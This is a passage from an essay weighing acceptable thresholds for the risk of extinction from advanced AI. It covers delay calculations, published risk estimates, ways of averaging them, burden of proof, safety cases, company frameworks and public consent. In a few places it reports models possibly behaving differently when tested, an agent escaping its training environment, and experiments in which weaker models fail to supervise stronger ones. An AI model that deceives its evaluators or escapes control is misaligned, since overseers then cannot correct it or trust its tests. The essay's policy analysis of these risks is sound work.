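This reverses the argument from the cost of delay. When we counted only people now alive, a one-year delay had to cut the risk by up to 0.78 percentage points to be worthwhile. If we count everyone who might ever live, it has to cut the risk by only one in a billion, which is nearly eight million times less.

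Bostrom's 2026 paper is consistent with his 2003 paper, although it favours fairly short delays. In 2003 he wrote that the answer depends on who counts, and that a person who cared only about people who exist or will exist anyway should put more weight on speed and balance deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe. In 2026 he worked out that case in detail. For such a person, removing one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about 15 months.

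The figure of 10 million years also depends on the future being long and on distant years counting fully. At a discount rate of 1% a year, which is within the range used in Jones's model, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year. Without discounting, if people still faced a 0.01% risk of extinction every year after AI arrived, the future would last 10,000 years on average, and the same reduction would be worth about 100 years of delay.

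### Waiting for ever is a different choice

*Astronomical Waste* supports waiting to build advanced AI, but it is a poor argument for never building it. Suppose humanity can settle the stars only with superintelligence. Without it, 10^10 people live on Earth at a time, and with it there could be 10^23. If humanity must build it now or never, the break-even rule gives a tolerable risk of almost 100%. The same concern for future people therefore supports an extremely strict limit if humanity can safely wait, and hardly any limit if it cannot.

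The rule from the previous section, p = h/(h + k), covers the cases in between. Suppose safety work lowers the risk from AI at a rate, k, of 20% a year. If there are no other existential dangers, the yearly danger of waiting, h, is only the one in a billion lost to delay, and people should launch when the risk from AI falls to about one in 200 million. If other dangers add 1% a year, they should launch at 4.8%. A threshold below 1% makes sense as long as the other dangers are below about 0.2% a year.

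Kent discusses a cruder version of this idea that some people at Brookhaven and CERN had considered. Under this "asteroid test", a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is about one in 100 million to one in a billion a year. Russell gives the same figures for AI.

Kent thinks the test is too lax. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by saying that everyone dies of something. People may also be able to deflect an asteroid, so we don't have to accept even the natural risk. He is right that one danger does not excuse another, but his objection is weaker against a technology that would remove some of the existing danger, as a safe superintelligence might.

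### Counting people who may never exist

Kent also calculated a limit that includes future generations. If 10^10 people live on Earth at a time for a billion years, each for a century, extinction now would prevent 10^17 future lives. That is 10 million times the number he had counted before, so his limit falls from 10^(−15) to 10^(−22) a year. Using Bostrom's figure of 10^23 people at a time would lower it to 10^(−35). A regulator could not use a limit that changes by a factor of 10^13 depending on a guess about space travel.

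At this scale, a remote chance that going ahead would save lives matters just as much as a remote chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Kent concedes that a collider experiment might lead to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10^(−15). Similarly, a pause in AI development might have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to say whether going ahead or pausing is riskier, and the advice depends on the answer.

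This hardly affects the argument against a 2% risk, because 160 million expected deaths among people now alive are bad enough. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future generations but now considers it "an impractical detour". He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill everyone by 2030.

Many people also doubt that failing to create someone is a loss at all. Kent finds some support for counting future lives in the British waste rules, which say that people living at any time in the future deserve at least as much protection as people today. But those rules protect people who will exist and might drink contaminated water, and after extinction there would be nobody to protect. Kent finds it hard to say who bears the loss. He thinks policy should follow the majority's view, but says people have not debated the question enough for anyone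 to know what that view is.

Someone can give future people some weight without counting them fully. Bostrom's conservative estimate is 10^16 future lives on Earth. If each counts for a millionth as much as a life today, they add the equivalent of 10 billion present lives to the 8 billion people who would die in an extinction. A one-year delay would then be justified if it cut the risk by about 0.34 percentage points, instead of the 0.78 required when future people are ignored. If each counts for a ten-thousandth, 0.006 points would be enough.

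## Comparing the threshold with the estimated risk, and who decides

Almost every published estimate of the risk from AI is far above both Russell's limit and Compton's. Whether the risk exceeds a threshold between 1% and 10% depends on whose estimate one believes, since the estimates range from below 0.01% to above 99%.

### What the current estimates cover

Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% in September 2026, while backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views and that Hubinger also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

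Reports of Hubinger's figure differ in ways that matter when comparing it with a threshold. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) might refer only to the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, omits that condition and reports the figure as the chance that AI actually kills everyone within ten years. If the figure does assume a lack of proper safeguards, the overall risk is lower. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of having proper safeguards, and that they would remove the danger, should halve the figure.

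Company heads have given similar numbers for less clearly defined outcomes. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is specifically for human extinction.

The main survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, before the recent large improvement in AI agents' abilities. In answer to one question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across the 1,321 answers.

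Forecasters tend to be less worried. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average estimate in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Growiec and Prettner attribute about three of those five percentage points to AI. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

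*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates ranging from less than 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Axios reports that LeCun calls any such number a wild guess.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Event | Period | Acceptable at a threshold of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None of the three |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | None of the three |
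| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated | 10%, at the very lowest |
| Researchers' mean, 2023 | 16.2% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | None of the three |
| Researchers' median, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 1%, 2% and 10% |
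| LeCun | Below 0.01% | "Doom" | Not stated | 1%, 2% and 10% |

None of these estimates lies between 1% and 2%, so the same estimates exceed either threshold. Raising the threshold from 2% to 10% does change which estimates exceed it. The estimates also cover different periods, which makes the gaps between them look smaller than they are. Spread evenly over time, a 3% risk by 2100 is about 0.04% a year, while a 10% risk in a decade is about 1% a year, some 25 times as much.

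### What a forecast assumes people will do

A threshold applies to the risk of building advanced AI, but many forecasts also cover futures in which nobody builds it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and a 10% chance that it would cause extinction if built. The forecaster's overall estimate of extinction from superintelligence is then 3%. Someone with a threshold of 5% might take that as permission to build it, although building it would carry a 10% risk, twice what they accept.

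Some surveys state the condition on which their risk estimates depend, which brings the answers closer to what decision-makers need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the danger from AI depends on how carefully companies build it and how well governments oversee them, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the idea of a fixed risk, and writes that people used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks as if building it meant rolling "grim cosmic dice". He opposes stopping development, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

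This correction is fair, but one can still ask how much risk is acceptable from AI built in a particular way and at a particular speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the risk can become very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not expect them to do the same for superintelligence. Amodei also puts no number on "very small", so outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic is from the point at which it would stop.

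Growiec and Prettner remark that company heads quote risks of 10% to 25% and carry on. This need not mean that their threshold is 25%. Suppose the world faces a 20% risk if a careful company stays out of the race, and 19% if the company joins and its rivals copy its safety methods. Joining lowers the risk, even if nobody at the company would have chosen a risk of 19%. Amodei gives this kind of reason for founding Anthropic. Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing pushes others to race as well, which could easily cancel the one-point reduction. If several companies reason this way and some of them are wrong, together they can create a risk that all of them consider intolerable.

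### Two guesses and two averages

A single percentage can hide a lot of doubt. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 0.2% if alignment is easy and 20% if it is hard, and has no idea which. The ordinary average is 10.1%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is much lower:

√(0.002 × 0.2) = 0.02, or 2%.

At a threshold of 5%, this person would refuse on the first figure and accept on the second.

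When one person is unsure which of two risk estimates is right, the ordinary average is the right summary. If 1,000 worlds went ahead, half with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe and half with a 20% risk, we would expect catastrophe in one of the safer worlds and 100 of the more dangerous ones, or 10.1% of the total. The geometric mean of the two risks is 2%, which would imply only 20 catastrophes.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers come from two forecasters who each know something the other does not. The ordinary average barely reflects how optimistic the lower forecast is. If that forecast fell by a factor of ten, to 0.02%, the average would fall only from 10.1% to 10.01%, while the geometric mean would fall from 2% to 0.6%. Statisticians who combine forecasts this way usually take the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives 2.2% for the original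 pair.

The same problem arises with real answers in the 2023 survey, where the median of 5% is below a 10% threshold but the mean of 16.2% is above it. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers, and the median ignores how high those answers were. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide. Someone who thinks many of the highest answers are careless will prefer the median, but should have some evidence of carelessness besides the answers being high.

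Doubt of this size also makes information valuable. If the person with two guesses has a break-even risk of 10%, and a future without AI scores 100, then a future with AI that works must score about 111. Going ahead without knowing more has an expected score of 99.9, so they should narrowly refuse. If they could first find out whether alignment is easy, they would go ahead only if it was, and their expected score would rise to about 105. A reliable answer would therefore be worth up to 5% of the value of the whole future, enough to justify a good deal of research and some delay.

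### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to be used this way. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The estimates therefore depend on the judgement of forecasters, and nobody has been able to test how well they predict this kind of event.

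Even a good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can accurately estimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 5% chance. If none of the first ten happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 1.5 to 1. If none of the first 100 happens, the ratio rises to about 60 to 1, but forecasts of human extinction can't be tested 100 times.

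Gold criticizes Hubinger on similar grounds, arguing that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert's measurement, even though no field has a track record of predicting such events.

The surveys support some of this. In the 2022 round of the researcher survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. When the question was limited to cases where people fail to control AI, the median was 10%, even though the broader question already includes those cases. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be due to chance, but it is large enough to change whether the risk passes many thresholds. The public's answers are even less consistent. When American pollsters offered a choice of phrases, two-thirds of people called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When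 the same team later asked for a percentage, the average was 26%, although the answers were heavily skewed.

Estimates can also change within an hour. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. A newcomer's estimate evidently depends a great deal on which arguments they have heard, though people should change their minds when they hear good ones. The audience had also chosen to attend, and its median estimate before the talk was about ten times that of AI researchers.

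Researchers themselves disagree partly for the same reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. The survey cannot show whether learning about the danger makes people worry or whether worried people go and learn about it.

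Asking language models doesn't avoid the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' question. The models learned from human writing, including many arguments about p(doom), so their answer is hardly independent of human opinion.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the separate criticism that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That may be a reason to spend less time on the question, but it does not make any particular answer wrong.

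Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose measures that are worth taking even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development on the basis of a p(doom). This is sensible advice about precautions such as protecting computer networks and watching for new diseases. It helps less in deciding whether to build superintelligence, because no policy on that question does well on every estimate of the risk. Governments have to decide anyway, and one that allows superintelligence acts as though the risk were below its limit, whether or not it names a figure.

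Rough numbers are good enough when every plausible estimate lies on the same side of the threshold. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is thousands of times Russell's limit, so someone who accepts his limit can ignore the dispute about estimates. But a threshold between 1% and 10% falls in the middle of the estimates, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest against the thresholds that people propose most often.

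They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Critics of the AI companies can reply that the belief that superintelligence would be safe enough is also controversial, and that a company that acts on it endangers people who reasonably reject it.

### Who has to prove what

When estimates are this uncertain, the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is 2% and plausible estimates range from 0.2% to 20%. If developers must show that the risk is below the threshold, they will fail because the highest estimate is ten times the threshold, and AI development will stop. If critics must instead show that the risk is above the threshold, they will also fail, because the lowest estimate is a tenth of it, and development will continue.

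Someone who decides by expected value needs neither rule. If they give the two ends of the range equal probability, the average risk is 10.1%, which is too high to tolerate. But they have to choose those probabilities, and that choice raises the same dispute about who should get the benefit of the doubt.

Häggström thinks developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they have "utterly failed" to do so. No finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested, so developers can trust the results only if they already know that it would not deceive them, which is a large part of what the tests were meant to establish.

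OpenAI has accepted a version of this burden. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, like those that other dangerous industries prepare. OpenAI describes this as a goal, because new abilities appear at each level and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Moving the requirement from release to training matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models that same month, after an agent escaped from the closed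 environment where it was training.

In 2025, Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant". *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian report copied on News Sniffer, defines this as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90%. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He hoped that several companies reaching the same result by a shared method would create the political pressure for common safety rules.

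In the students' experiments, weaker AI models supervised stronger ones in several games, including a debate and a search for flaws hidden in computer code. The students then calculated how often supervision would succeed across a fixed gap in ability. With the best arrangements, the success rate was about 52% in the debate game and about 10% in the coding game. The chance of failure therefore ranges from about half to nine-tenths, depending on which game one thinks is most like controlling a superintelligence. Nobody can yet calculate which game that is, whereas the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb could calculate how fast burning air loses energy.

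Even so, outsiders could check a published calculation. A company that claimed a 1% chance of losing control would have to state its assumptions, and others could change them to see how much the estimate moved. But the company might choose its assumptions to get the number it needed.

### Do any rules state a probability?

Companies mostly set limits on what a model can do. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI used the worst of the four grades to decide whether it could release a model or keep developing it. Anthropic and Google adopted similar schemes. None of these frameworks, as first published, included an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

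The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes much the same approach. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define risk levels by what their models can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. The companies decide what is acceptable and explain why.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) argues that limits on risk are better founded in principle than limits on AI abilities, but harder to apply reliably. It recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which abilities would be too dangerous, and then make day-to-day decisions mainly by testing for those abilities. It also argues that regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

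A company that followed this advice might start by setting a limit of 1%. If it estimated that a model able to do its own AI research would carry a 5% risk without special safeguards, it would hold back any such model until its safeguards had removed at least four-fifths of that risk. If the company had not set a limit first, it could still write the same rule about AI research, but nobody would know whether the rule allowed a risk of 1% or 10%.

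The latest proposals skip that step too. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

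Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather give up on superintelligence than let people lose control of their future to it. This preference compares two certain outcomes, so it doesn't set a threshold for risk. Someone could share it and still accept a 10% chance of losing control by accident.

For a measure of ability they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes training a language model as teaching it to predict text. If the model gives probability p_i to the i-th piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces

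loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely continuations. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ widely in what they can do, and a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan and Pachocki both discuss how to measure models, but a regulator would also need an estimate of the danger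 at each level of loss or ability to know how much risk it was allowing.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls Altman and Brockman's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the post ties its first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. But until a company names a level at which it would stop, Downes is right that there are no limits in practice.

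Amodei's plan for legislation would add a speed limit on AI that improves itself and place outside evaluators inside the companies. In a CBS interview in September, he compared these evaluators to food inspectors and suggested that the pace they could keep up with might help set the limit (龙, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, in Chinese). A speed limit would be easier to enforce than a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but a company could obey it and still run a risk that most people would refuse.

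### Asking the passengers

In Häggström's analogy, the taxi driver asks before trying to jump the bridge. Häggström writes that Altman, by contrast, has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. On this view, a threshold is incomplete unless it specifies who has accepted it. A person may accept a 2% risk of their own death for the answers to the great questions, but that does not entitle them to accept it for everybody else.

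In medicine, doctors need the patient's informed consent. Häggström doubts that this can work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto and only one in a billion wanted to use it, about eight people would refuse. The chance that nobody refused would be roughly one in 3,000. A universal veto would therefore block AI at any level of risk, along with most other large projects and much of the technical progress that has made people richer. But he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything less than a universal veto should not be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out.

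Häggström argues that the decision requires collective consent. In his 2025 paper, he asked for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he wrote that it is reasonable to ask for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before the most momentous step in human history. He criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

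Requiring majority consent would itself set a threshold. Suppose five voters agree on the size of the risk, but the highest risks they would accept are 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Three of them would accept any risk up to 1%, so that is the majority's limit. If four of the five had to agree, the limit would be 0.5%. The average of their thresholds is much higher, at 7.3%, because it is raised by the voter who would accept 30%, whose vote counts the same as anyone else's.

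Real voters would also disagree about the size of the risk, and each would compare their own estimate with their own limit. A badly informed public might accept a risk that it would reject if it knew more, or reject one that it would accept. Children and future generations would have no vote. A majority could still impose the risk on a large minority, which Hansson objects to.

Refusing AI also affects people without their consent. Amodei told CBS that his father died of hepatitis C a few years before a new drug raised the cure rate from about 40% to 95%, and he rejects a complete ban because it would permanently give up such advances. A patient in his father's position might accept a high risk but be outvoted. Amodei does not think the decision belongs to him. According to 龙, he wants everyone to have a say and does not want people to feel that a few companies are doing as they please.

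It is hard to know how much risk the public would accept, because pollsters have mostly asked about policies instead. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a survey the following year. PauseAI's *polls and surveys*, a list from a group that campaigns for a pause, includes an American survey in which 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. In a British poll on the same list, 74% wanted the government to prevent anyone from quickly creating superhuman AI.

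These answers suggest that many people want more caution than the companies have shown, but we cannot tell from them the highest risk those people would accept. Someone may support a ban because they would accept a 10% risk and believe the actual risk is 30%, or because they would accept 1% and believe it is 2%. Others may support a ban mainly because of concerns about their jobs.

Visitors to the website *should we build asi* vote on the gamble itself. The gamble is a 90% chance of a world without disease, where people live as long as they like and everyone is richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance that every human dies. In this scenario, superintelligence is built only if most people vote yes. The voters are whoever visits the site, so the result can't be taken as the public's view, and each vote shows only whether that person would accept a 10% risk. To find the public's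 threshold, a pollster would have to offer different risks to different random groups and see where support fell below half. The pollster would also have to specify what happens if most people vote no. People might refuse a 10% risk today if they could have safer AI in twenty years, but accept it if the alternative was never having AI.
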